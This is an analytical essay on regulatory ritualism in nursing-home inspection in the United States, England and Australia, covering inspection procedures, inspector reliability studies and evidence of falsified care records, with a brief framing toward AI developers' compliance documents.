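# Regulatory ritualism in nursing-home inspection, and what it suggests about AI developers' compliance documents

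## What regulatory ritualism means and how the nursing-home study was done

Regulatory ritualism means following the procedures that a regulator prescribes while losing focus on the goals those procedures should serve. The idea grew out of research on nursing homes and their inspectors. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) presents findings from following inspectors in the United States, England and Australia since the late 1980s. In all three countries, private business had taken over a growing share of elder care, and governments had responded with more rules and more inspectors. The homes produced a great deal of paperwork in response. AI developers now write compliance documents too, some because a law requires it and some because they promised to, and it is an open question how many of the nursing-home findings apply to them.

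One inspection in a large American city shows what ritualism looks like. A paramedic had complained that two nurses stood waiting for the ambulance instead of trying to resuscitate a resident in cardiac arrest, who died. The inspectors who followed up the complaint, accompanied by a researcher, found rodent droppings and a live rat. Nobody had trained the staff in resuscitation. For three weeks, many residents had been getting their evening sleeping pills at eight in the morning. During earlier enforcement, the regulator had required the home to add goals to its care plans, which set out what each resident needs, and the staff had done so. One goal was to keep food out of a purse three days a week, and another was to smoke in the bedroom only three days a week. A third, for a man the staff considered upset and demanding, was to control himself twice a day.

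The home had added goals to the plans, as the regulator asked. But the staff had picked goals that a resident could hardly fail to meet, and meeting them would have improved nobody's life. Braithwaite and colleagues call the inspection ritualistic as well. The inspectors thought that the home should probably close, but they did little because a nursing-home lawyer had recently given them a hard time over another case and they didn't want to go through that again. Regulators can fall into ritualism as easily as the people they regulate. Ritualism also differs from fraud, although the two often occur together. In this case, nobody forged the goals, and anyone who opened the file could read them.

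### Merton's five adaptations

The word "ritualism" comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton, who classified how people adapt to the goals their society teaches them to want and the approved means of reaching them. A person can accept or reject the goals, accept or reject the means, or replace both with others. Braithwaite and colleagues substituted regulatory goals for Merton's cultural goals, and the path set by regulatory standards for his institutional means.

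| Adaptation | Goals | Means | In a nursing home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Accepts | Accepts | Managers endorse what the regulator wants and take the recommended path to it |
| Innovation | Accepts | Rejects | Managers find their own way to the same result |
| Ritualism | Rejects | Accepts | Managers take the recommended path and stop caring where it leads |
| Retreatism | Rejects | Rejects | Managers give up on both, as in some of the worst homes in the study |
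| Rebellion | Replaces | Replaces | Managers pursue other goals by other means, mostly when the regulator has just changed its standards |

The authors admit that applying Merton's table to nursing homes distorts it a little, and it fits imperfectly in at least two ways. First, Merton's ritualist rejects the goal, whereas under the authors' definition a ritualist only loses focus on it. A nurse may care a good deal about her residents and still spend the shift on forms. Second, a home's director of nursing, owner and night staff may each belong in a different category of the table. The Australian survey handled this difficulty by asking directors of nursing about their own attitudes and sorting the answers into a handful of postures towards the regulator.

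Conformity and ritualism have the same entry under means in the table, so an inspector who checks only whether staff followed the procedure cannot tell them apart. In the home with the rat, an inspector who checked only that the plans contained goals would have found nothing wrong. The same inspector would mark down an innovating home even if its residents were doing very well.

### Rituals of comfort and the ten types

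Merton describes the ritualist but does not explain why anyone would keep demanding rituals from a nursing home. Braithwaite and colleagues draw their explanation from Michael Power, a British scholar of accounting, who argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audit had become a "ritual of comfort" that reassures those who order it, whether or not it reveals much about the thing audited. They apply this idea to politics. After a scandal, the minister needs to show that it cannot happen again. A new check is quick to announce, while it is hard to prove to voters that experienced inspectors using their own judgement are getting good results. Since big scandals are rare, the minister will probably have left the job before the next one, and the check will appear to have worked. The head of the agency, in turn, wants reassuring reports from inspectors, who want a paper trail from the home's administrator,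 who wants it from the nurses, who want it from the care assistants. The care assistants, who are the worst-paid people in the building, end up filling in forms to reassure someone they will never meet.

The book distinguishes ten types of ritualism:

| Type | What people do |
|---|---|
| Rule | Write another rule and leave the problem unsolved |
| Objectivity | Insist on an objective measure where a subjective judgement would do more for care |
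| Documentation | Keep the paperwork in order while the care is poor |
| Protocol | Stick to the set procedure even when it makes the outcome worse |
| Random sampling | Check residents picked at random, and so misjudge or miss the problems of the home |
| Scientific | Inspect badly in the course of imitating good science |
| Legal | Keep to the letter of the law and ignore its spirit |
| Technological | Fix on a technical remedy that misses the problem |
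| Participatory | Hold consultations that leave the supposed participants bored or shut out |
| Market | Hold to free markets as good in themselves even when they leave people worse off |

The ten types overlap. The book notes that many of its examples belong to two or three types at once, and the care plans with easy goals could equally be called documentation ritualism or legal ritualism. Different parties are also responsible for different types. A home can commit documentation ritualism on its own, but only a legislature or an agency can commit rule ritualism, and officials imposed the random sampling on inspectors. Market ritualism fits the opening definition least well, since a market is hardly a procedure that a regulator prescribes to a home. The book's example is a government that privatises a public monopoly to create competition but hands it to a private monopolist. The list is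 more useful for recognising ritualism than for explaining why it happens.

### How an inspection runs

Most of the scenes in the study take place during inspections. The American inspection, the most elaborate of the three, is the best one to follow from start to finish. This section describes it as it ran during the fieldwork.

In the United States, federal officials wrote hundreds of standards for nursing homes, and state inspectors checked whether homes met them. Australia, for a time, had 31. An American home that lost its federal certification also lost its funding from Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Few homes could survive that loss, because Medicaid paid for more than two-thirds of American nursing-home beds.

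A team of four to six inspectors usually visited each American home, compared with two in Australia and one in England. In a 1990 federal count, the average annual inspection took 156 inspector-hours on site. In the later years of the study, the team chose many residents for its sample before arriving, using data the home had submitted. If the home reported unusually many pressure sores, for example, the sample included more residents with pressure sores. The visit began with a tour of the building, during which inspectors would remark that a man's nails needed attention or that a bed was rusting. Sensible managers fixed such problems before the team left. Little of this reached the report, and Braithwaite and colleagues estimate that inspectors wrote up at most one in ten of the failures that came to light during the American fieldwork.

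After the tour, the inspectors turned to the records, which took up most of their time. They treated anything that had not been recorded as not having happened. If they had noticed a resident who had a black eye and was tied into a chair, for example, they would take the resident's file, often thicker than a brick, to a side room and look for the reason for the restraint and a doctor's signature approving it. They would check whether the nurses' notes explained the black eye, whether the home had invited relatives to the meeting that planned the resident's care, and whether staff had recorded untying the restraint every two hours. If an aide had handled the resident roughly, they would also check the aide's file and any abuse investigation.

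Inspectors also followed nurses on the medication round and counted mistakes, and an error rate above 5 per cent put the home in breach. They watched meals and took the temperature of refrigerators and tap water. From 1990 they interviewed residents more systematically and met the residents' council, but they gave a resident's word little weight against a written record. In one home, several residents said separately that they were not getting the physical therapy shown in their records. The team discounted each report separately because the records contradicted it, and nobody went to see whether the therapy took place. A complaint usually led to a finding only if a document supported it. Relying on documents in this way is a serious weakness if homes falsify them, and the researchers saw a good deal of falsification.

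Each evening the team compared notes. On the last day it held an exit conference, a meeting of ten to twenty people at which the inspectors told the managers what they had found. Managers had usually heard the bad news already, because the teams tried not to surprise them. A written finding that the home had failed a standard was called a deficiency, and the home had to answer it with a plan of correction saying how it would fix the fault. The inspectors' supervisors at a regional office judged the plan, rather than the inspectors who had seen the fault. Normally nobody checked that the home had done what it promised by the date it gave.

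From 1995, a grid linked deficiencies to sanctions. It graded each deficiency's severity in four steps, from a potential for minimal harm to immediate jeopardy, and its scope as isolated, a pattern or widespread. Certain combinations of severity and scope made a sanction mandatory on paper, which could be a fine of up to $10,000 a day, a stop on public payments for new residents or, as a last resort, loss of certification. Homes usually avoided sanctions by correcting the deficiency before the inspectors came back. In 2003, regulators proposed 1,979 fines under the federal system and imposed 209.

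English and Australian inspections had the same basic structure but gave different weight to its parts. English inspectors often left within three hours and seldom stayed longer than a day. In Australia, under the system that began in 1987, the exit conference was a real negotiation, which once lasted five hours, and inspectors followed up on plans more closely than American inspectors did.

### How the researchers worked

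The team's main method was to observe inspections. By their own count, its members watched all or a large part of 157, though the figures in the country chapters add up to 158 (52 for the United States, 37 for England and 69 for Australia). They also took the inspectors' training courses, where John Braithwaite failed one of the examinations, and sat in on staff meetings, care-planning meetings, residents' councils and penalty hearings.

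The American fieldwork took fourteen trips between 1987 and 2006 and covered 26 states with 80 per cent of the country's nursing-home beds. The researchers chose the states with the most beds, except for Pennsylvania, which refused them, and added six smaller states for balance. They interviewed 162 state inspectors during inspections, 235 officials at state head offices and 17 federal regulators. The states usually chose which inspections the researchers saw, and would have had reason to choose good ones. To counter this, the researchers picked four periods in Chicago, six weeks in all, and watched every inspection there during those periods. Over the years they observed 22 of the city's 23 state inspectors at work.

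England got less attention. The researchers watched 43 inspectors and interviewed 62 staff of the fifteen district health authorities they visited, each of which then ran inspections in its own way. Most of this work took place between 1989 and 1993, and they saw only four inspections in 2004, after a national inspectorate had taken over. The book's account of English inspection therefore rests largely on the older, local system.

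The numbers come from Australia, where the researchers drew what they describe as a random sample of 410 nursing homes and interviewed the director of nursing in each, with a response rate of 96 per cent. Inspectors filled in questionnaires on 406 of the homes. A second wave followed two years later, after the homes had been inspected again, and the researchers also talked with owners and groups of staff. At another 50 homes, nurses working for the researchers rated compliance independently of the government inspectors, and the nurses and inspectors then tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. A separate survey reached 191 inspectors and their managers, 93 per cent of those approached.

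The 410 homes were in four large metropolitan centres, in New South Wales, Queensland, South Australia and Victoria (Makkai and Braithwaite 1994, *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*). The results hold for city homes, and applying them to a small home in a country town requires an extra assumption.

The team could use one wave of interviews to compare directors' beliefs with their homes' compliance. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai asked whether homes complied better when their chief executives expected to be caught and punished. They found partial support for an effect of expected detection, but none for an effect of the expected likelihood or severity of punishment. In *Criminological Theories and Regulatory Compliance*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1991) used interviews with the same number of chief executives to test four traditional theories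 of crime, and found partial support for each. Such comparisons leave the direction of cause uncertain, since a director may well have learned what to expect from inspectors because the home had a poor record.

With a second wave of data, *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) tested whether an inspection team's attitude was associated with a later change in compliance, and found that it was. Compliance improved after visits from teams that disapproved of the faults while treating the staff with respect, and fell by about as much after visits from teams that stigmatised them. This is better evidence than a single snapshot, but teams were not randomly assigned to homes, and the study measured compliance with standards rather than how residents fared.

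The researchers' presence also changed some of what they recorded. Australian inspectors began to speak of "Braithwaite homes", and their bosses complained in memos that they were not inspecting enough of them. Inspectors asked the researchers whether they had seen the same things, and the answers sometimes affected a decision. In one American home, an exit conference had just ended without a serious finding when John Braithwaite asked how that was consistent with so many medication errors. The inspectors realised that the error rate, 7.8 per cent on their final count, was over the limit. They ran upstairs after the administrator to change the report, leaving the director of nursing in tears.

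This kind of interference makes the observed inspections unreliable as a source of statistics on how many deficiencies inspectors find, but it does less damage to the evidence of ritualism. People who know they are being watched have a reason to hide their shortcuts, so the ones they took in front of a researcher probably understate what went on otherwise. Going along also let the team compare what inspectors said in the car, what they saw on the wards and what they wrote, which archives alone would not have allowed.

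The study cannot show how much regulation helped or harmed residents. Every home in it was subject to inspection, so there was no uninspected group for comparison, and medicine, staffing and the residents changed along with the rules over two decades. Braithwaite and colleagues say they could not run randomised trials, which would have assigned homes to different kinds of regulation by chance. They drew on trials by other health researchers where these existed, but those trials covered particular questions about care and inspection, not whole national systems.

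## A thousand American rules against 31 Australian standards

By 1986, American nursing homes had to meet more than 500 federal standards. Most states had added at least as many of their own, so a typical inspector checked about a thousand. The Illinois code alone contained over 5,000 regulations on quality of care. In 1987 Australia introduced a system with 31 broad standards. The researchers expected inspectors to apply these inconsistently, but two of the researchers, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), later concluded in *The Politics of Legalism* that Australian inspectors agreed with each other far more often than American inspectors did, because the Australian standards were few and vague.

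In the article, a rule tells people what to do in given circumstances, while a standard names a goal and leaves the method open. American officials called their requirements standards too, but many were so specific that they worked as rules.

### Why everyone asked for more precision

The American rules multiplied gradually through complaints about individual standards. Suppose an inspector fails a home on a broad standard, while another home in much the same condition passes. The first home complains to its industry association, which tells the regulator that the standard is vague and the judgement subjective, and asks for tighter wording. Consumer groups also want tighter wording, because they doubt that anyone can enforce a vague standard. Legislators can please both sides with one amendment, telling the industry that it makes the rules fairer and consumer groups that it will stop inspectors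 from going easy on bad homes. They split the broad standard into two narrower ones, and some years later they split each of those into two or three.

Other groups had their own reasons for wanting more specific rules. Federal officials partly blamed vague wording for weak enforcement by the states. Lawyers learn to distrust vagueness, whichever side they act for. The scientists who advised the government wanted every inspector to measure the same thing in the same way, so they favoured protocols, or set procedures for checking a standard. Braithwaite and colleagues point out that after a scandal, a new rule also gave journalists and campaigners a concrete result to show for their efforts. The rule cost the state very little, since it typically added no inspection time. Inspectors made room for it by checking older rules a little less carefully, including rules the same campaigners had won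 earlier.

The Institute of Medicine's *Improving the Quality of Care in Nursing Homes* (1986) is independent evidence of this demand. Its committee reported that providers, consumer advocates and many regulators had complained for years about vague standards and inconsistent inspectors. The committee wanted standards as precise and detailed as possible, although it accepted that professional judgement could never be eliminated. It also reported complaints that inspections rewarded "paper compliance", and wanted inspectors to look at how residents were doing rather than at a home's written policies.

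Braithwaite and Braithwaite doubt that nursing-home regulations can be both few and precise. They cite a 1984 report by an Illinois legislative commission, which recorded complaints that the regulations were too numerous, too vague and too detailed. Adding detail to reduce the vagueness makes the other two problems worse, and it may not even reduce the vagueness, because the new rules usually contain vague words of their own.

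The belief that precision makes inspections more consistent persisted after the 1980s. AAHSA, an American association of care providers, later hoped that a new inspection method would substantially improve consistency. A 2021 guide from the consumer group NursingHome411 still describes protocols as a way to promote it.

### The 31 standards and how inspectors used them

Australia's reform followed a series of scandals and two parliamentary inquiries. The federal government negotiated the standards with the states, the industry, professional bodies, unions and consumer groups, and they settled on very broad wording. Separate standards covered respect for residents' dignity, a homelike environment, and the correct and appropriate use of restraints. All 31 came under seven objectives: health care, safety, social independence, freedom of choice, privacy and dignity, a homelike environment, and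 variety in daily life. Critics called the standards "motherhood statements". The researchers agreed at the time and, with some embarrassment, assured the American regulators they met that the standards were only a start.

Inspectors rated each standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". They had a 20-page guide to the key issues, but no set procedure for collecting evidence. A team of two or three spent an average of six and a half hours in a home, and the median home had 38 beds. Usually the next day, the team went through the standards one by one and listed what it had seen for and against each. If the team didn't have enough evidence on a standard, someone had to go and get more. The team then returned to the home to explain its ratings, and the managers could offer information that might change them. If the home appealed against enforcement, the team had to give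 its worksheets to a review panel, so it could not safely skip a standard.

Even with only 31 standards, Australian inspection reports often ran to more than 50 pages until 1990, because teams had to justify every rating in writing. The government then let them write one statement for each of the seven objectives, which cut the reports to about ten pages.

The ratings depended heavily on what residents told the inspectors. Managers of nursing-home chains complained that the same food had passed in one home and failed in another. Braithwaite and Braithwaite see no inconsistency, because the inspectors were rating whether residents liked the food, and residents of two homes may well differ. Inspectors who might never agree on what good food is could still agree on whether the residents were satisfied.

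Critics also objected that confused residents would mislead inspectors. Residents often did, but the inspection team usually found the mistake before settling the rating. The researchers collected the reasons for 889 disagreements between inspectors and directors of nursing, and the directors blamed misinformation from residents in only 3 per cent of them.

### How often inspectors agreed

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if the results are true. Braithwaite and Braithwaite give the example of a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, which measures consistently but is always wrong. Inter-rater reliability is how closely two inspectors agree when they assess the same home independently.

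The main Australian evidence comes from 50 homes where nurses working for the researchers checked the government's ratings. Braithwaite, Braithwaite and colleagues (1991), in *The Reliability and Validity of Nursing Home Services*, found very strong support for the reliability of the standards in general, but had doubts about some. The study covered 30 government teams in New South Wales and Victoria. One of two experienced nurses rated each home independently during the official visit, and she and the team were not allowed to discuss the standards.

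The researchers filled quotas for the size, ownership and state of the homes and for the make-up of the teams, instead of sampling at random. They told the nurses to favour homes with problems, where there would be more to disagree about. The nurses did so, and the homes in the study met 18 standards on average, compared with 23 for all homes.

The team and the nurse rated the home separately, then compared their ratings. They could change them after explaining their reasons, and again after the home responded. The reliability coefficient for the total score over all 31 standards was 0.93 at the first comparison and 0.96 at the two later ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

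For single standards, the researchers also calculated a coefficient called kappa, which corrects for luck. Two inspectors who each pass 90 per cent of homes at random will both pass the same home 81 per cent of the time. Kappa removes this effect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the inspectors agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. The team and the nurse gave the same rating on "homelike environment" in 88 per cent of homes at first and in 94 per cent after conferring, though nobody had expected inspectors to rate this standard reliably. Braithwaite and colleagues report kappas of 0.77 to 0.89 for it. If those are the values before and after conferring, chance alone would have produced agreement in slightly under half of the homes. For the standard on restraints, kappa ranged from 0.83 to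 0.87.

The coefficients for the total score are probably not kappas, although the 2007 book calls them that. The 1995 article doesn't, and kappa in this form compares categories, whereas the total is a sum. Two totals can also match when the ratings behind them differ, for example if the team fails a home on food and the nurse fails it on privacy. The figures for single standards are therefore better evidence that inspectors saw the same faults.

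American researchers had run similar tests, and their results were much worse.

| Place and year of report | Homes | Who inspected | Time between visits | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 1982 | 20 | State team and federal team | 30.5 days on average | Both teams cited 8% of all the deficiencies found |
| New York and Massachusetts, 1985 | 13 | State team and independent team | None | Both teams cited 58% of all the deficiencies found |
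| Tennessee, 1987 | 21 | Two teams from the same state department | One day | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |

The delay between the two inspections explains little of the disagreement. Homes tend to fix deficiencies after an inspection, so the second team should have found fewer. But in Tennessee it found twice as many as the first. The number also rose sharply in Wisconsin, where, according to an internal government memorandum, most of the deficiencies the federal team found had existed when the state inspectors visited.

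These percentages are not directly comparable with the Australian ones because they leave out every standard that both teams passed, which the Australian figures count as agreement. In Wisconsin, the two teams found 437 deficiencies between them and disagreed on about 400, or 20 per home. If they were rating 500 standards in each home, they agreed on about 96 per cent of the ratings, which is higher than the Australian result for "homelike environment". But both teams passed nearly everything, so chance alone would have produced about 95 per cent agreement. Kappa is about 0.13, far below the Australian values.

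Australian inspectors passed homes much less routinely. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the ratings were "met", and the nurse was no more likely to agree with the team about a pass than about a failure.

### How inspectors coped with a thousand rules

Part of the Wisconsin project suggests that the long list of rules helped cause the trouble. Five two-person teams of nursing-home professionals rated nine homes on 11 criteria and agreed fairly well, with an average reliability of 0.78. Scores on a refined version of this measure were barely correlated (0.12) with the number of deficiencies that government inspectors cited in another 65 homes.

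No inspector could keep a thousand rules in mind. Braithwaite and Braithwaite found that inspectors relied on a general sense of good care, such as controlling infection and protecting privacy, which probably came more from their professional training than from the regulations. When they saw something that conflicted with it, they searched the code for a rule to cite. One inspector asked, "How about 1220 A?", then considered 1220 B, and then considered using both. The researchers described this process to a number of inspectors, who agreed that it was basically how they worked.

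Once the team had matched its complaints to rules, the leader ticked "met" for all the remaining standards without reading them or asking whether anyone had checked. Tying up a resident without good reason, for example, might breach the rules on restraint, doctors' orders, choice and freedom of movement, but the team might cite only the first and pass the home on the other three. This was the American process at its best, and in the worst cases inspectors divided up the standards and each wrote up a share with little discussion.

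Habit and training influenced which rules inspectors remembered. A Midwestern inspector said her colleagues used about 10 per cent of the state rules repeatedly and never used most of the others. An administrator said he could predict the findings from the inspectors' professions, since a nurse would find nursing faults and a pharmacist would find pharmacy faults. In some states, certain rules had dropped out of use simply because everyone had forgotten them.

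One Chicago team found food problems at a home that looked so serious that the inspectors could not investigate them properly and still check everything else before the federal deadline. They marked every dietary standard "met" and left the food for two weeks, until a dietitian could come. The researchers went back with the dietitian, who failed the home on many of the same standards. By then the first report had already gone to the federal government, where anyone reading it would have thought the kitchen was in good order.

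Legislators had written specific rules partly to limit inspectors' discretion, but the long list of rules gave them more. One Chicago inspector explained that she could cite a single fault under a rule the home had broken last time, which made it a repeat violation. She could also cite it under a minor rule with no real consequences, or under both rules, which made it a more serious finding. Inspectors chose according to how bad the home was overall and how hard its staff were trying. That may be sensible, but the rules were supposed to prevent this kind of personal judgement.

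Day and Klein (1987) also found that inspectors kept their discretion under detailed rules. *The Regulation of Nursing Homes* compared Britain with Virginia and New York, where inspectors behaved in much the same way as their British counterparts despite very different formal systems. This makes it harder to blame the number of rules alone for the gap between America and Australia.

Inspectors sometimes ignored a rule for the residents' sake. One in Chicago noticed that a man and a woman in adjoining rooms shared a toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither could use it, and moving either would have upset them, so he let it pass. He warned the managers that another inspector might still cite them. Australian inspectors could avoid this inconsistency because they were told to consider only the outcome for residents.

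### Protocols and random samples in practice

Inspectors also lacked the time to follow protocols in full. In the resident interviews that began in October 1990, they worked down a list of questions until they ran out of time or saw that the resident was exhausted. They got proper answers to the early questions and skipped or fudged the later ones. A state manager told the researchers that his staff would eventually "streamline" the protocol and do it their own way. Every state had to cut something and each made its own cuts, so a procedure meant to make inspections uniform became another source of differences between them.

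A protocol can do well in a trial, where inspectors have only one to follow, and still fail in ordinary use, where they may have 30 others. Homes also learn what inspectors will count. If inspectors count attendance at activities, managers can wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. Administrators told the researchers they liked protocols for this reason: "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." A manager who knew the protocol could prepare records to match it, and some of those records were false.

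In 1985, evaluators tested Sentinel Health Events, a well-regarded set of outcome measures that New York had developed, and found its reliability disappointing. The most common reason was that inspectors had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, the protocol told inspectors to judge from the resident's chart whether a pressure sore was improving. One inspector watched staff treat the sore and found that the care was poor and the sore was getting worse. The evaluators counted this as an incorrect departure from the protocol. By their measure, an inspector who read only the chart would have done the job properly even if the conclusion was wrong. The evaluators still expected the new system to be more reliable than the old one because it had more structure.

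Braithwaite and colleagues would reserve protocols for faults that are unusually hard to measure, or for homes that have failed a more open-ended inspection. They would add new protocols only if inspection hours also increased.

Before October 1990, inspectors also had to choose residents at random for detailed review. Scientists thought this made the findings more reliable. Industry associations supported it too, and some regulators suspected their motive was to keep inspectors away from the worst-treated residents. Trainers warned inspectors that if they claimed to have found a pattern of failures, a company's lawyer might question their grasp of statistics.

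A random sample is a good way to estimate how common a problem is, but a small one can easily miss a few serious cases. The researchers saw teams select 16 residents from a home of 80. In a simple random sample of that size, a neglected resident has a one-in-five chance of being selected. If four residents are badly neglected, the sample has a 40 per cent chance of missing all of them. Two teams that sampled the same home separately would have only about three residents in common, so they could reach different conclusions even if both made no mistakes.

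Inspectors routinely cheated when choosing which residents to sample, some of them on principle. They might add a resident who complained of mistreatment or looked neglected during the initial tour. One team included a resident who had made a complaint, so that the home would think the inspectors had found the problem themselves and would not know who had reported it. Another sampled each floor separately because care seemed to differ between floors.

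Other cheating merely saved work. One inspector had a long chat over lunch with a resident she knew, realised she already had half the information she needed, and added her to the sample. Inspectors also liked residents with several problems, because the protocol required a certain number of people with restraints, catheters, pressure sores and so on, and one person with all of them could fill several places. The inspectors knew they had to hide this. One explained that if you had to take every fifth name, you could number the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5, so that the sixth name was chosen instead of the fifth.

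An inspector who followed the procedure honestly might spend most of the first day sorting residents into categories, drawing the sample and recording how she had drawn it. Four nurses once argued for 37 minutes about whether group therapy counted as physical therapy before phoning their supervisor to settle it. A team that stuck to the random sample might have to ignore a resident whose neglect it had already noticed, but if it cheated, the sample was no longer random and could not support the statistical claims that had justified using it.

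### Objections to the comparison

Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit that their claim about the two countries "may simply not be true". All the studies were small and had design flaws. They reply that the gap is very large and fits what they saw at 103 inspections, 59 in Australia and 44 in the United States. That fieldwork helps explain the gap, but it is weaker as independent confirmation because the same researchers also carried out the Australian reliability study. *Developing Quality Measures for Home and Community Care*, from the Australian government agency AIHW, later cited their work when it adopted a similar method for home care, but did not repeat the original test.

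The Australian study also compared inspectors only with a nurse working in the same state, so it did not measure the serious inconsistency that the researchers suspected between states. The American system did have this problem. One later count found 1.8 deficiencies per home in New Mexico and 14.3 in Nevada. Using a single nurse instead of a second team was another weakness, although it probably lowered the Australian scores, because when the nurse and the team conferred, the nurse admitted to missing something important more often than the team did.

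Even if the gap is real, the comparison cannot show which difference between the systems caused it. Australian standards were fewer, vaguer and more dependent on residents' views, and Australian inspectors used neither protocols nor random samples. They also discussed every standard, and 93 per cent of directors of nursing had attended a course on what the standards meant. Perhaps the discussion and training mattered more than the wording. Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly accept this. They think regulators should put less effort into wording and more into improving conversations between inspectors, staff and residents.

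A long form can evidently give consistent results when a nurse has time to apply it to one resident. Braithwaite and colleagues acknowledge that nurses who completed the Minimum Data Set (MDS), the standard assessment of each American resident, agreed closely with one another. An inspector, however, has only a few days to check a whole home against a thousand rules.

The difference in agreement may also be partly statistical. With 500 standards, an inspector who finds a fault can cite it under 499 wrong ones, whereas an Australian inspector had only 30. Some American teams may therefore have noticed the same poor care but cited it under different standards. Braithwaite and Braithwaite reply that this doesn't help a home that has received the wrong citation, and that a system that invites such errors is badly designed. They are right that the home has a grievance, since a citation can lead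 to a penalty. But the possibility of such errors makes low agreement on rules weaker evidence that inspectors disagreed about the quality of care.

High agreement could also mean that Australian inspectors had all missed the same things. For example, to check whether residents controlled their own money, they asked staff about the home's system, looked at some documents, and asked residents and visitors whether they had problems. Inspectors who did this tended to reach the same rating. A full audit might have shown that the home was cheating residents, and the auditor would then have been right to disagree with the inspectors.

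The 1991 study tested validity only in limited ways. In one check, the directors of nursing in the main survey rated their own homes, and their total scores correlated at 0.88 with the inspectors' scores. But they gave these ratings soon after an inspection, so some may have been repeating what the inspectors had told them. Courtney (1997) was more sceptical in *Quality and policy in nursing homes in Australia*. She studied life in the homes through observation and interviews, and argued that official language about the standards had obscured what residents and staff experienced. She thought it was still an open question whether the standards had brought the benefits the government expected.

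Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that American inspectors sometimes investigated more thoroughly. Inspectors who followed nurses on medication rounds often discovered error rates of 10 per cent or more, which the initial Australian visits consistently missed. Those who watched staff treat pressure sores found serious sores that the home had recorded and treated as milder ones. The Braithwaites still deny that this thoroughness caused the low American reliability, pointing out that inspectors ticked most of the hundreds of standards without any evidence. But they recommend that Australia copy the American practice of watching staff give treatments.

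## Care records and inspection days in American nursing homes

American inspectors rely on care records, which makes sense only if the records are accurate. Several research groups have tested their accuracy by watching the care or asking residents about it, then comparing what they found with what staff had written down.

### Toileting, turning and meals

The most detailed evidence concerns incontinence. Some incontinent residents can stay dry if staff take them to the toilet at set times, and each home reports in the MDS which residents are on such a programme. Each home's quality indicators are based on MDS data. Schnelle and colleagues (2003) examined whether homes with good scores on two of these indicators gave better incontinence care.

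Two systematic reviews, *Evidence for publicly reported quality indicators in residential long-term care* and *The Resident Assessment Instrument-Minimum Data Set 2.0 quality indicators*, describe a study of two incontinence indicators. The team studied 347 residents in 14 homes for the first indicator, the share of residents who were incontinent, and 432 residents in 16 homes for the second, the share who were incontinent and had no toileting plan. All the homes scored in the best or worst quarter. Over three days, the researchers assessed nine parts of incontinence care by interviewing residents, testing how well they could move and reading their records.

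Staff in the better-scoring homes more often recorded both a resident's history of incontinence and help with toileting. This is unsurprising for the second indicator, since a home can improve its score just by writing more toileting plans. But residents in these homes did not report getting more help, and neither did residents recorded as being on a toileting programme. Braithwaite and colleagues call this "the ugly face of ritualism".

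*A Standardized Quality Assessment System To Evaluate Incontinence Care* reports that 103 incontinent residents whose MDS put them on a toileting programme said staff helped them 1.3 times a day, while 114 who were not on a programme said 1.0. The researchers treated these figures as the same, and both were too low to keep anyone continent.

These results depend on what residents said, and the 2003 comparison relied on residents who could report their care accurately. Simmons and Schnelle (2001), in *The identification of residents capable of accurately describing daily care*, had studied 177 incontinent residents in four homes to find a way to identify such people. The findings may not hold for residents with severe dementia, although it is hard to see why staff would follow a plan more faithfully for someone who couldn't complain.

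Residents who got help three or four times a day were more than twice as likely to be able to stand unaided as those who got none. Braithwaite and colleagues suspect that staff helped the people who were easiest to help. The 2003 study more charitably attributed the pattern to staff using poor criteria to decide who was suited to a programme. It is also possible that regular trips to the toilet helped residents keep their strength, and that those who got no help became weaker as a result.

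The gap was even clearer for turning. People who cannot move themselves get pressure sores if they lie in one position too long, so their care plans often include turning every two hours. According to Braithwaite and colleagues, Bates-Jensen and colleagues (2003) found records of two-hourly turning for 95 per cent of the residents at risk, but observation showed that staff did not move 78 per cent even once every three hours. If both percentages cover the same residents, at least 73 per cent had turning records that did not match their care.

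Staff also record how much of each meal a resident eats. Pokrywka and colleagues (1997) and Simmons and colleagues (2002) both found that these charts differed from what observers saw at mealtimes. A Chicago dietary inspector told Braithwaite and colleagues about a food supervisor who could see a lot of food coming back on the trays but couldn't work out who was going hungry, because the charts recorded everybody as eating well. The false charts misled the home's own managers as well as the inspectors.

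Schnelle, Osterweil and Simmons (2005) argue in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Home Care and Medical-Record Accuracy* that inadequate records hold back improvement because they support an "illusion of care". Publishing quality indicators may not help. Schnelle, Bates-Jensen and colleagues (2004) note in *Accuracy of nursing home medical record information about care-process delivery* that this policy rests on the assumption that residents' outcomes are related to the care that staff provide.

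### Invisible ink on the knots

Researchers can check whether staff untie restraints every two hours, as they are supposed to, without watching all day. They put a fluorescent mark, invisible in ordinary light, in the middle of the knot. If someone unties the knot, the mark moves, and researchers can see the change under an ultraviolet lamp.

Braithwaite and colleagues describe a test of this kind by Joseph Ouslander (spelled "Oslander" in the book). In most cases, staff had recorded a release from restraint that had not happened. During the 1980s, inspectors ran a similar test using felt-pen marks and mostly got the same result. One old woman covered the mark with her hand when she realised the inspector was trying to win back some of her freedom.

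*Reducing and managing restraints in long-term-care facilities* used invisible ink to test a remedy for prolonged restraint. At the start, 54.1 per cent of restrained residents at one site and 60.1 per cent at another stayed tied for more than two hours. The researchers then required staff to lift each resident every two hours and put down a pad of a different colour, which a supervisor could check at a glance. The figures fell to 13.9 and 19.4 per cent.

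Three weeks after the programme ended, the figure was still only 14.2 per cent, but three weeks later it had risen to 47.7 per cent. Staff evidently could release most residents on time, and they did so while supervisors could easily check the care itself. The habit did not last long without such checks. The researchers' presence may also have contributed to the improvement.

### Why the records were wrong

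Some staff falsified records deliberately, and Braithwaite and colleagues were surprised by how many admitted it. Night staff, who had less to do, went through the day's charts and filled in any turning or medication that was due, whether or not it had happened. Others signed for training sessions they had not attended. Inspectors sometimes discovered the fraud through a small detail, such as a nurse's record of giving a drug the home had never received. In another case, the minutes of an infection control committee described the condition of a resident who had died a year before the supposed meeting.

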